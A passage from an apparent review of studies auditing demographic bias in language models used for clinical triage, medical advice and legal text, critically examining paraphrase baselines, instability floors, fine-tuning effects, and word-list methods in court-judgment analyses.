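where $d_i$ is 1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it did the reverse. For both models $\beta$ was about −0.5, so describing the same person as a woman made "professor" less likely. This was highly significant.

If a model gave "professor" a probability of 50%, a shift of −0.5 would lower it to about 38%. But these models usually gave one answer a very high probability, and the gender swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The bias is real, but it would matter mainly for ambiguous biographies.

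Yang and colleagues did not use this directional test on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes/no decisions about people, which weakens their conclusion about that dataset. They found that none of 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but their measures ignored direction. Changing a white person to a Black person raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. If the paraphrases moved some answers towards "yes" and others towards "no", while the change of race mostly moved them towards "yes", the effects could look equally large even though only the effect of race was systematic.

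Yang and colleagues stress that their method can show whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute but cannot establish whether using that attribute is wrong, and no choice of measure can remove this limit. For example, a model could exceed the paraphrase baseline because it correctly ranks lupus higher for women. MedPerturb avoids the most obvious cases by excluding conditions that only one sex can have, but conditions that are more common in one sex could remain. The paraphrases also require medical judgement, because a small change of wording in a clinical text can alter how serious a symptom sounds. If that happens often, the baseline will be too high and the test will miss real effects.

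### When the answer changes without any edit

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a clinical agent, a model that works through triage, tests, treatment and paperwork in turn. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs on the same case disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an auditor cannot use a figure measured on another model.

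It is tempting to conclude that a flip rate no higher than the floor means no bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. If a model says "yes" with probability $p_0$ for one version of a patient and $p_1$ for the other, the floors for the two versions are $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$ and $f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$, and the expected flip rate between them is

$$\frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

Suppose a model offers an opioid to a man with probability 0.5 and to a woman with the same symptoms with probability 0.4. The floor, which is the flip rate when the patient's sex stays the same, is 50% for the man and 48% for the woman, or 49% on average. Changing the sex raises the flip rate by only $0.1^2$, or one percentage point, to 50%. An auditor comparing those two rates could easily miss that the woman is ten percentage points less likely to get the drug. The difference is much easier to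 see if the auditor counts the flips in each direction. Only the man gets the opioid in 30% of pairs and only the woman does in 20%, whereas a model that ignored sex would produce the two outcomes equally often.

Making the model always choose its most probable word reduces the randomness but may not remove it. With that setting, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answers every time they were rerun, but the answers from a model on an online service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Testing with this setting also means testing a different system from the one a hospital would use if it keeps the random choice.

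Repeating the prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it, because repetition doesn't account for sensitivity to wording. When Yang and colleagues compared the MedPerturb edits with repeated runs of the original text, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect. Only two of those 14 were also significant when the edits were compared with the paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain some of the gap. Still, with repeated runs as the only control, the larger model would have appeared sensitive to gender on two of the three questions.

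### Names, dialect and explicit labels

Even a study with a good baseline has to choose how to tell the model who the patient is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this: a first name, an explicit label such as "Black male", an earlier conversation with someone from the group, and, for race only, African American English. Three models answered 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, written so that the right answer did not depend on race or gender.

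Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine cases. Two cues led to opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured in eight of the nine cases for race and eight of the nine for gender. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, but two careful audits of the same model could still reach opposite results.

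Models often fail to recognise a user's demographic group from indirect cues. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label, but at most 11.2% of the time from a name and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. A test based on names may find no bias because the model did not connect the name with a group.

Demographic cues also change other features of the prompt. Dialect changes the grammar of the whole request, and earlier conversations make the prompt longer and introduce new topics. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. It seems to have reacted to the wording without inferring anyone's race. People who write in that dialect would still get different advice, and removing racial stereotypes might have no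 effect on this.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately. CLIMB used names to measure associations and explicit descriptions to measure diagnoses, and this difference alone could make its two tests disagree.

### Two audits of general models

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested general models on a much larger scale. Omar also led the review of 24 studies described earlier. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) reports in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that the study tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected 1.7 million answers. One version of each case had no demographic label, and the other 31 each had a different one. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the labels led to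 systematic differences in urgency, imaging and referrals for mental health care.

Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. This check does not provide an instability floor, because many individual answers can change while the overall share of "yes" answers stays the same. This matters less here than in MedPerturb, because random changes tend to cancel out when researchers compare averages over thousands of answers. A more serious gap is that neither the unlabelled version nor the repetitions show how the models would have reacted to an added label with no demographic meaning.

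The audit of pain treatment by Young and Matthews, from November 2026, had more controls. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They stated the patient's race and sex in some prompts and used only names in others, with at least two names per group. They compared each patient with a white man on the same case, using the same random seed where the system allowed it. They also measured how often answers changed when they repeated a prompt with a new seed. A test can also fail because models copy from the prompt. In a pilot, two of the four models copied the patient's own pain score every time, so the researchers removed it from the prompts.

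Of 1,386 comparisons between groups, none was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant when the researchers corrected only within each model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. On the clinician's cases, no average difference in rated pain exceeded 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Changing the patient's identity changed answers about as often as repeating the prompt did.

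The evidence about opioids is less conclusive. Even with 50 cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often some models offered opioids. The study also had no paraphrase baseline, though this matters less because it found almost no differences. Most of the commercial models were small, inexpensive versions, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. The results also don't contradict those of Omar and colleagues, who tested other models on other decisions.

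Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

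## A triage model fine-tuned on nurses' urgency ratings

CLIMB mostly compared medical models with relatives of their starting models. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, from October 2026, compared a fine-tuned model with its actual starting model. The researchers fine-tuned a general model to rate how urgently children in an emergency department need care, then gave both models the same test. According to the paper, the fine-tuned model changed its rating about a third as often as the starting model when the researchers added a phrase about the child's race, language or circumstances.

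### How the researchers trained and tested the model

Many US emergency departments rate patients on the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 patients need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 patients are at high risk. Levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the nurse expects the patient to need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

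*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, an earlier paper by the same team (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), describes the training. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 245 practice cases from the index's handbook, with expert ratings, and on 117,247 visits to one children's hospital, with the triage nurses' ratings. Qwen2.5-7B itself wrote a short summary, or vignette, of each visit. The researchers used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights less precisely.

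Both models were tested on 352 other visits to the same hospital. The starting model's urgency rating differed from the nurse's in 182 of them and the fine-tuned model's in 91, so fine-tuning taught the model something about the task.

For the bias test, each model rated the plain vignette, then the same vignette with one line added, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured". The 39 added lines covered 18 subjects, including race, housing, previous visits and how crowded the department was. The prompt told the models to rate only the child's clinical condition and listed the kinds of information to ignore.

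Adding a phrase changed the model's urgency rating in 16.02% of tests before fine-tuning and 5.27% after. The published rates for the 39 individual phrases average 19.7% and 6.0%, so the overall figures seem to cover a somewhat different set of tests. In both cases, the rate fell by about two thirds.

### Larger models and medical models

The researchers also tested several versions of MedGemma, an older medical model called MedLLaMA2, and OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS reasoning models, which have 20 and 120 billion weights. The first two columns of figures give the share of ratings that changed after a phrase about race or language was added. The last column comes from the earlier paper.

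| Model | Changed, hospital cases | Changed, handbook cases | Disagreed with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 5% | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 16% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23% | 11% | 46% |
| MedGemma 4B | 13% | 10% | 68% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| MedGemma 27B, text and images | 40% | 29% | 45% |
| MedLLaMA2 7B | 11% | 3% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 27% | 57% |
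| GPT-OSS 120B | 53% | 26% | 53% |

Neither size nor medical training was enough to make a model stable. The smallest MedGemma changed its rating much less often than the two larger ones, and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS changed its rating far more often than Qwen2.5-7B. But the study did not test the general models that Google built MedGemma from, so it cannot show whether medical training made the MedGemma models more or less stable.

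MedGemma's results are also strange. In 55% of the demographic tests on hospital cases, the text-only 27B model moved the child by more than one level. Randomness cannot explain this, because the model gave identical ratings when the researchers ran the unaltered cases five times. It is hard to believe that the word "Asian" or "English" so often led a medical model to rate a child as two levels sicker or healthier. The extra line may instead have changed the form of the answer, and the researchers do not explain how they handled answers without a usable rating.

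MedLLaMA2 was the most stable model on the handbook cases, but in the earlier paper it rated 81% of the hospital cases as more urgent than the nurse had. Its stability may come from giving nearly everyone the same answer, as with Meditron on the obesity questions.

The handbook cases are a weaker test of the adapted model than they appear. The audit presents them as external, but they seem to be the same 245 cases that the researchers used in training the model.

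### The language test, counted in cases

The starting model changed 91 of its 352 ratings when the researchers added that the family needed an interpreter, and 67 when they added that the family's language was English. The first figure alone would therefore overstate the evidence of language bias. After fine-tuning, the model changed 19 ratings with the interpreter line and 22 with the English line.

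| Added phrase | Less urgent, before | More urgent, before | Less urgent, after | More urgent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 | 13 | 6 |

A model that reacts to any extra line will react to both phrases, so the gap between their rates measures the effect of language better than either rate does alone. The gap is a rough substitute for the sensitivity baseline that the study lacks. It was 24 cases, about 7% of the total, in the starting model and 3 cases in the other direction in the adapted model.

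Even the gap of 24 understates the problem, because it ignores the direction of the changes. For each phrase $c$, let $U_c$ be the number of children rated more urgent and $L_c$ the number rated less urgent. The difference between the phrases is then

$$(U_{interpreter} - L_{interpreter}) - (U_{English} - L_{English})$$

For the starting model this is $(60 - 31) - (17 - 50) = 62$, and for the adapted model it is $(6 - 13) - (6 - 16) = 3$. The starting model clearly treated children as more urgent when their families needed an interpreter, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of this difference.

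The adapted model may still have rated some children differently depending on their family's language. The researchers compared each phrase with the plain vignette but not with the other phrase, so their totals are consistent with 3 to 41 such children. For the starting model, the number was at least 43, since the interpreter phrase raised 60 ratings and "English" raised only 17.

### Danger signs

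A model could also become stable by ignoring anything added to the vignette. To check for this, the researchers added real danger signs. Adding "actively seizing on arrival" raised the urgency in 86% of cases before fine-tuning and in every case afterwards. For severe pain, the figure rose from 64% to 90%, and for new confusion, from 78% to 89%. In the remaining tenth or so of cases, the child was probably already at level 2, the correct level for severe pain or confusion.

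The adapted model had therefore not learned to ignore additions in general. It did less well with a subtler addition, a statement that the child would probably need laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous fluids and medication. This statement should move a child from level 4 or 5 to level 3 and leave other children's levels unchanged. It should never lower the urgency rating, but the adapted model lowered it in 18 cases, compared with 5 before fine-tuning.

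### The differences that remained

Fine-tuning reduced the other social and economic effects less evenly than the effect of language:

| Added phrase | Less urgent, before | More urgent, before | Less urgent, after | More urgent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 64 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 9 | 55 | 5 | 10 |
| Commercial insurance | 65 | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| Uninsured | 51 | 18 | 14 | 6 |
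| Low-deprivation neighbourhood | 48 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| High-deprivation neighbourhood | 26 | 24 | 4 | 7 |

(The 7 in the last row follows from the total number of changes, because the published percentage does not correspond to a whole number of children.)

The phrases for stable and unstable housing pushed the starting model's ratings in opposite directions. They changed similar numbers of ratings, 66 for stable housing and 64 for unstable housing, so counting the changes alone would not have revealed the bias. Most of the difference between their effects disappeared after fine-tuning.

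The results for insurance are less reassuring. Before fine-tuning, the model lowered the urgency of 14 more children when they were described as commercially insured than when they were described as uninsured. After fine-tuning, the gap was still 13, although the total number of changes had fallen by more than half. When children rated more urgent are also counted, the difference between the two phrases fell from 27 to 16.

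The adapted model lowered the urgency of 18 children when the phrase described a low-deprivation neighbourhood and of 4 when it described a high-deprivation one. The audit reports no significance test for this gap. Even under the least favourable assumption, that no child was in both groups, a split of 18 to 4 would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Because the audit tested 18 subjects, this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

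In all these pairs, the phrase describing the better-off child lowered the urgency rating more often. People don't usually fear this pattern from a medical model, but it is still unjustified, since two equally sick children should not wait different lengths of time because of their addresses. The audit calls such reductions "undertriage", but it measures them against the model's own first rating, so some may be corrections of a rating that was too urgent.

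One effect got worse after fine-tuning. Mentioning that a child arrived during a busy night or weekend led the starting model to lower its urgency rating for 25 children, and the adapted model to do so for 37. Crowding might tempt staff to rate patients as less urgent, but it doesn't change how sick a child is.

### Why the adapted model was more stable

The model's training text was drawn from hospital records. Aljohani and colleagues list the fields in those records as the child's age, main complaint, vital signs, examination findings, medical history, the nurse's free-text note, the urgency rating and identifying numbers, with none for race, language or insurance. A nurse could have mentioned an interpreter in the free-text note, and the researchers do not report searching for such mentions. But the vignettes were supposed to be concise clinical summaries, so few of these details are likely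 to have survived.

It is tempting to conclude that the model learned to ignore race, language and insurance because it never saw them. This is conjecture, and there is a difficulty with it. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a vignette and $y_i$ the recorded rating. If no vignette mentions insurance, nothing in this sum penalises the model for using it. Training on vignettes that did mention insurance, but in which it had no connection with the rating, would have given the model a direct reason to ignore it. Leaving it out only avoids teaching the model a new association.

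The phrase about a busy night is also evidence against the simple version of the idea. It changed 47 of the adapted model's ratings, more than any other phrase, even though arrival time is not among the listed fields either.

A simpler explanation is that the adapted model became better at the task and so had fewer borderline cases. If the starting model gives level 3 a probability of 42% and level 4 a probability of 40%, almost any added line could reverse their order. If fine-tuning on thousands of similar cases moves the probabilities to 80% and 10%, the same line will rarely matter, whether it concerns insurance or the weather. This would make the model more stable in general without specifically reducing its bias. The smaller gap between the two language phrases suggests that fine-tuning also reduced bias there, but a general gain in confidence would shrink that gap too.

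The way the researchers read the models' answers may also have contributed to the improvement. For the adapted model, they describe comparing the probabilities of the five possible ratings. They also describe having models write out an answer, but do not specify which method they used for the starting model. If the methods differed, part of the improvement may not be due to the training.

Aljohani and colleagues already have models that could help separate these explanations. They also trained versions on the handbook cases alone and on 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 hospital vignettes, and saved the model after each tenth of the full set. They audited only one adapted model for bias, and auditing the others would show whether stability grew along with agreement with the nurses. Testing the data explanation properly would require training one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the existing vignettes and another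 on the same vignettes with insurance details added at random.

### An earlier result with Flan-T5

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a similar advantage for fine-tuned models in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*. They fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, a general model from Google, to find sentences in clinic notes about matters such as a patient's job, housing or transport. They then had GPT-4 add a race and usually a gender to invented sentences, so that a "widower" might become a "Hispanic widower". The added words should not affect whether the sentence mentions a relationship.

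Flan-T5 changed its answer in 14.3% of these pairs and ChatGPT in 21.5%. When the models had to find only circumstances likely to cause the patient difficulty, such as unemployment, the rates were 9.9% and 18.2%. Both differences between the models were statistically significant.

This was not a paired comparison, because ChatGPT is a different and much larger model. The researchers did not run the bias test on Flan-T5 before fine-tuning, when it may have been just as stable or more so. They also had no baseline for harmless edits, and ChatGPT, which was not trained on this task, may simply have been less consistent at separating the categories.

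Of the 462 patients in the training data, 86% were white, 24 were Black and 8 were Hispanic. If fine-tuning did make Flan-T5 more stable, a balanced set of patients is unlikely to be the reason.

### Bias in the nurses' ratings

The triage model learned to reproduce nurses' ratings, which can be biased. Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, identified children at one trauma centre whom nurses had placed at level 4 or 5 but who then needed admission, oxygen or certain medicines. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of such undertriage were 1.6 times as high for children whose families preferred Spanish. They were also twice as high for white children as for Black children, the reverse of what earlier studies had suggested. So the direction of bias at one hospital doesn't reliably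 predict its direction at another.

Bias in nurses' ratings can also depend on the kind of visit. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* examines mental and behavioural health visits at several hospitals and reports that Black children were more likely than white children to receive too low a rating, as were Hispanic children and those whose families preferred Spanish. The triage model's training set excluded visits mainly for mental or behavioural health, so the model could not have learned this pattern from them.

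A model can reproduce such label bias even when the text it is given never mentions race or language. Suppose that nurses working through an interpreter learn less about the child, write shorter notes and rate some sick children as less urgent than they are. The vignettes do not mention the interpreter, but they are short, and the model learns to associate short vignettes with low ratings. The model would then pass the audit, as the invented heart-attack model passed its counterfactual test, but children from Spanish-speaking families would still wait too long.

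The audit would be especially likely to miss this, because the researchers chose test cases with unusually complete records. They did this to compare several ways of presenting the same information to a model. As a result, the test provides little evidence about children whose notes are sparse.

Agreement with the nurses doesn't show whether the model is biased either. When doctors reviewed the first 100 test cases, they agreed with the nurse's rating in 74. The adapted model agreed with the nurses in 74% of all 352 cases. That is a good result if the nurses' mistakes are spread evenly among patients, but copying a bias in the nurses' ratings would also raise the model's agreement with them. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that their model may reproduce existing practice, and they plan to check ratings against patients' later outcomes and the care they needed. To find out whether the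 mistakes affect some families more than others, they would also have to link those outcomes to each child's race, language and insurance.

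## Gender and race in court text and in models trained on it

Much legal text describes no actual person, unlike triage notes, which describe individual patients. A statute defines an offence for everyone, and a contract often sets out what two companies owe each other. Court judgments describe people as offenders, victims, tenants or employees, though usually in a judge's words. A model trained on legislation would therefore learn about men and women from very different material than a model trained on judgments.

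*Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it* (Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç, 2022) describes a widely used legal corpus that the Law2Vec word embeddings were trained on. Of its 123,066 documents, about 62,000 are EU legislation and 53,000 are British legislation. Most of the rest are Canadian or Australian, and only 68 files contain US Supreme Court decisions. By contrast, the legal model in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* continued its pre-training only on US court opinions.

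Counting words for groups of people is harder in legal text than in medical text. British statutes long used "he" for any person, so the law on burglary could call a burglar "he" whether the burglar was a man or a woman. Judgments often call people "the appellant" or use only their surnames, so a test based on first names has little to count. In US opinions, "Miranda" usually refers to the warning that police give suspects, not to a woman, and a program that counts "white" and "black" as words for race will also count Justice White and Justice Black, two former members of the Supreme Court.

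### Crime words and gender

Sevim and colleagues tested whether legal embeddings associate crime with men or women. They used Law2Vec and their own embeddings, trained on 327,248 documents of legislation from the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan, with no court decisions. They also trained separate embeddings for each of the five jurisdictions.

The association test described earlier compares sets of words. This one uses a single gender direction, the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he":

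$$g = \frac{\vec{she} - \vec{he}}{\lVert \vec{she} - \vec{he} \rVert} \qquad \text{proj}(w) = g \cdot w$$

All vectors have length 1, so the projection lies between −1 and 1. A negative value means that a word leans towards "he". The researchers compiled a list $C$ of 57 words connected with crime and averaged the size of their projections, ignoring the sign:

$$\text{CriBias} = \frac{100}{|C|} \sum_{w \in C} |\text{proj}(w)|$$

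Law2Vec had the highest score, 11.2. Every word on the list except "complication" leaned towards "he", and "burglary" leaned furthest, at −0.23. In the new embeddings, some crime words leaned towards "he" and others towards "she".

Sevim and colleagues think the Supreme Court decisions probably caused this difference, because the decisions reflect how often men and women really commit crimes. The generic "he" is a less likely cause, since the new corpus contains even more British legislation than the old one. But the two corpora also differ in which versions of the laws they contain, and the researchers cleaned the text and trained the embeddings themselves. Adding the court decisions to the new corpus and retraining would have tested their explanation.

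The leanings in the new embeddings may be mostly noise. Each word is a vector of 300 numbers. If the vectors pointed in random directions, their projections would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058, and the most extreme of 57 words would typically be at about −0.13 and 0.13. In the new embeddings for all five jurisdictions together, the most extreme words were at −0.15 and 0.16. Real word vectors are not random, so this comparison is only a rough guide. CriBias counts any distance from zero as bias, so even random vectors of 300 numbers would score about 4.6.

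The direction of the leanings also looks haphazard. "Damage" leans towards "he" in British, Canadian and Australian legislation and towards "she" in EU legislation. "Disregard" leans towards "she" in the British embeddings and towards "he" in the Canadian ones. Canada and Japan had the highest CriBias scores of the five jurisdictions and the fewest documents (5,811 and 817). Noise could produce that pattern, because training places rare words less precisely.

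Even a reliable leaning towards "she" would not show whether women appear in the text as offenders or victims. In the British embeddings, "harassment" leaned furthest towards "she", at 0.18, and women may well appear near that word as victims. Sevim and colleagues report that British and Australian legislation associates crime with women, but the association could be with either role.

The study cannot show whether legal text is more biased than general text, because all of its corpora were legal. That comparison would need embeddings trained the same way on an equal amount of general text, and a control list of words unrelated to crime, such as "invoice" and "bridge".

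### What debiasing changed

Sevim and colleagues then applied a method called hard debiasing, which removes the gender direction from every word that should be neutral. If $w_\beta$ is the part of a word's vector that lies along that direction, the new vector is

$$w' = \frac{w - w_\beta}{\lVert w - w_\beta \rVert}$$

Afterwards the projections of the crime words were practically zero. This was bound to happen, since the method deletes the quantity that the test measures. (It failed on the Japanese embeddings, whose small vocabulary lacked most of the word pairs that the method needs.)

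In a different test, however, debiasing made little difference. The researchers took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and had a clustering program sort them into two groups without using the "he" and "she" labels. The groups matched the labels for 97.9% to 100% of the words before debiasing, depending on the embeddings, and for 97.1% to 100% afterwards. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) had found the same problem in ordinary word embeddings and concluded that methods of this kind mostly hide gender bias.

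In legal text, though, the remaining clusters may not be about gender. Older statutes tend to use "he" alone, while newer ones more often use "he or she". The words nearest to "she" may therefore come from newer laws on newer subjects, and would still resemble each other after the gender direction was removed. Sevim and colleagues do not list the 1,000 words, so this is only a possibility.

To test whether debiasing damaged the embeddings, the researchers used them to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They represented each case by the average of its word vectors and trained a separate classifier for each of nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Debiasing changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in 47 of the 54 comparisons (six sets of embeddings on nine articles). The largest change was a fall from 79.6% to 72.7% with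 the Canadian embeddings on Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. This article had only 44 test cases, so the fall amounts to three cases.

Debiasing therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, which is unsurprising because it removes one direction out of 300 from an average over thousands of words. The researchers did not check whether the classifiers treated male and female applicants differently before or after debiasing, so the experiment does not show whether it helped anyone.

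Hard debiasing is hard to apply to BERT because BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence. *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models* (2024) measures bias in legal BERT models by inserting crime words from an FBI database into sentence templates. To reduce the bias, it instead tries fine-tuning the models on text from the European Court of Human Rights, and it checks their general legal ability on LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks.

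Switching between legal systems could affect the measurement of bias. After training on US opinions, the larger version of the legal ModernBERT model was better at filling in the names of US crimes but worse at filling in terms from the European court. Fine-tuning on European judgments might do the reverse and make a model worse at filling in FBI crime categories. As with some of the medical models, that loss could look like a reduction in bias. Testing how well the model fills in those crime names before and after fine-tuning would show whether this had happened.

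### An everyday word list in Swiss judgments

Word lists cause more problems when researchers apply them to a kind of text or a language they weren't designed for. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca, 2024) audited a dataset of 85,274 Swiss cases, about 50,000 in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. Each case has a description of the facts and a label for the outcome of the appeal, either "approval" or "dismissal".

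The list came from HolisticBias, an English collection of 769 terms that describe people by traits such as disability, body type or nationality. Wehnert and colleagues took the 70 terms that experts had marked as "dispreferred", machine-translated them into the three languages, and added synonyms, plurals and gendered forms. They then searched for the resulting terms in the 59,709 training cases, which they had split into 123,207 shorter passages.

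For each word, they asked whether its passages came from dismissed cases more often than chance would predict. The overall dismissal rate $\pi$ was 76.2%. If a word occurs $n$ times, $k$ of them in dismissed cases, the probability of a result at least this high is

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \pi^j (1-\pi)^{n-j}$$

The French word "victime" occurred 3,928 times. At the overall rate, 2,993 of these would have been in dismissed cases, and the actual number was 3,132. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in ten million. Wehnert and colleagues ran the same test for approvals, and these are some of the most frequent words that they classified as biased:

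| Word | Meaning | Occurrences | In dismissed cases | Classified as leaning towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| victime | victim | 3,928 | 79.7% | dismissal |
| berechtigt | entitled, justified | 712 | 79.8% | dismissal |
| intitulé | titled | 709 | 83.6% | dismissal |
| Opfer | victim | 672 | 79.6% | dismissal |
| en danger | in danger | 695 | 69.2% | approval |
| Hausfrau | housewife | 144 | 56.3% | approval |
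| Behinderte | disabled people | 143 | 68.5% | approval |

They classified 20 words as leaning towards dismissal and 27 as leaning towards approval. Their statistical standard was low. They accepted any $p$ below 0.1 and tested each word in both directions, so up to a fifth of words with no real connection to the outcome would have qualified. The test also assumes that every occurrence is independent, but a long case can supply several passages with the same label.

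More basically, many of these words don't describe a social group when they appear in a court judgment. "Entitled" is an insult in everyday English, but the German "berechtigt" is an ordinary legal term for someone who has a right to something. The French translation, "intitulé", refers to the title of a document. "JAP", presumably included because it is an ethnic slur in English, is among the words leaning towards approval, but in French-speaking Switzerland it is also the abbreviation for a judge who supervises sentences.

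Gendered word forms are also unreliable signs of a person's gender, because French adjectives agree with the noun they describe. A man can have a "main paralysée" (a paralysed hand), for example. The masculine "paralysé" was associated with approval and the feminine "paralysée" with dismissal, but this does not necessarily show bias against paralysed women.

The outcome labels are also easy to misread because they record whether the appeal succeeded, not which party won. If a convicted man appeals and the court dismisses his appeal, that may be the result the victim wanted. Wehnert and colleagues plan to identify the parties in each case, which would help show who won.

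"Hausfrau" (housewife) is the most interesting result, because the word describes a group and 44% of its occurrences were in successful appeals, compared with 24% overall. The most likely explanation is the type of case. In disability benefit cases, Swiss courts assess how far a disability prevents someone from doing housework, and these appeals may succeed more often. Comparing them with benefit appeals by people in paid work would test this explanation. The Italian equivalent, "casalinga", was instead associated with unsuccessful appeals.

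The list can also miss bias. It contains only terms that English speakers consider objectionable, whereas a court would normally describe a person by nationality or residence status. Judges could treat foreign nationals worse without using any of the 70 terms.

Wehnert and colleagues fine-tuned a Swiss legal model on the cases and examined which words influenced its predictions. Only "victime" and "Opfer", French and German for "victim", consistently pushed it towards dismissal. They conclude that these were accidental links between a word and an outcome, which they call language artifacts, rather than social bias. This seems right for the dataset, but such a link could still harm victims if the model rated their own appeals less likely to succeed because they contained the word. The researchers did not measure the word's effect directly by deleting it and running the model again.

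### Does the bias come from the judgment or the model?

With a summary, unlike a prediction, researchers can compare the model's output with the text it came from. Deroy and Maity (2023), in *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, counted male and female words in British and Indian Supreme Court judgments, in summaries by experts and in summaries by several models. LegPegasus and LegLED are summarising models that had been fine-tuned on 2,700 complaints and announcements of lawsuits from US courts. The researchers also tested versions with further fine-tuning on 693 British judgments and their expert summaries. The last column follows from the published counts:

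| British judgments | Male words | Female words | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full judgments | 94,407 | 53,826 | 36.3% |
| Expert summaries | 8,635 | 4,912 | 36.3% |
| ChatGPT, given a target length | 5,059 | 3,411 | 40.3% |
| LegPegasus | 4,929 | 3,545 | 41.8% |
| LegPegasus after British fine-tuning | 4,186 | 2,728 | 39.5% |
| LegLED | 5,299 | 3,416 | 39.2% |
| LegLED after British fine-tuning | 4,272 | 2,943 | 40.8% |

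The judgments contain far more male words than female ones, and the experts' summaries kept the same proportion. All the models raised the female share by a few percentage points, which Deroy and Maity call a slight bias for female-related words. Since the experts summarised the same judgments without this shift, it must come at least partly from the models.

That contribution could be harmless, because British judgments discuss other judges' opinions at length and most of those judges have been men. A summary that focuses on the parties would therefore lose many male words without treating anyone unfairly. The expert summaries may have kept more of them by reporting which judge wrote what. Counting only the words that refer to the parties would distinguish a change of focus from a change in how the model describes men and women.

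The last four rows form two paired comparisons, though Deroy and Maity do not discuss them that way. Fine-tuning on the same British data lowered the female share for LegPegasus by 2.3 points and raised it for LegLED by 1.6. On the Indian judgments, the share again fell for LegPegasus and rose for LegLED, by about one point each. (These figures also come from the counts, because the paper's percentages for the legal models on Indian judgments repeat the British ones.) If the models had learned the balance of male and female words in the expert summaries, both shares should have fallen towards 36%. But the changes are small, and a few long summaries of family disputes could account for them.

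The results for race are based on almost no data. The Indian judgments contained ten words from a thesaurus list for white people and none from the list for black people. ChatGPT's summaries contained two words from the list for white people, which the paper reports as 20%. Deroy and Maity sensibly conclude that there is no strong evidence of racial bias, but they could hardly have found any with so few words.

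They also report that some of the legal models strongly favoured particular country names. These names could be a better way to trace bias to its source. If a country appears in a summary but not in the judgment, the model must have added it, and the researchers could then check whether that country is common in the fine-tuning data.

Models that write legal arguments have more freedom to add such material. In *The biased co counsel*, a study of criminal defences written by AI, the system tended to explain women's actions by vulnerability in relationships, men's by calculated opportunism and trans women's by ideology. It also treated the defendant as a man by default. A model could learn these associations from crime novels or news reports as easily as from court records, so only a comparison of the same model before and after legal training could show whether that training strengthens them.

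The ModernBERT models would suit such a comparison of intrinsic bias, since the legal versions are public and their starting models are known. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* compares each legal version with its starting model on four legal tasks, with five runs per task. It does not test for social bias, but recommends that others do so.

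## Models trained to predict court decisions

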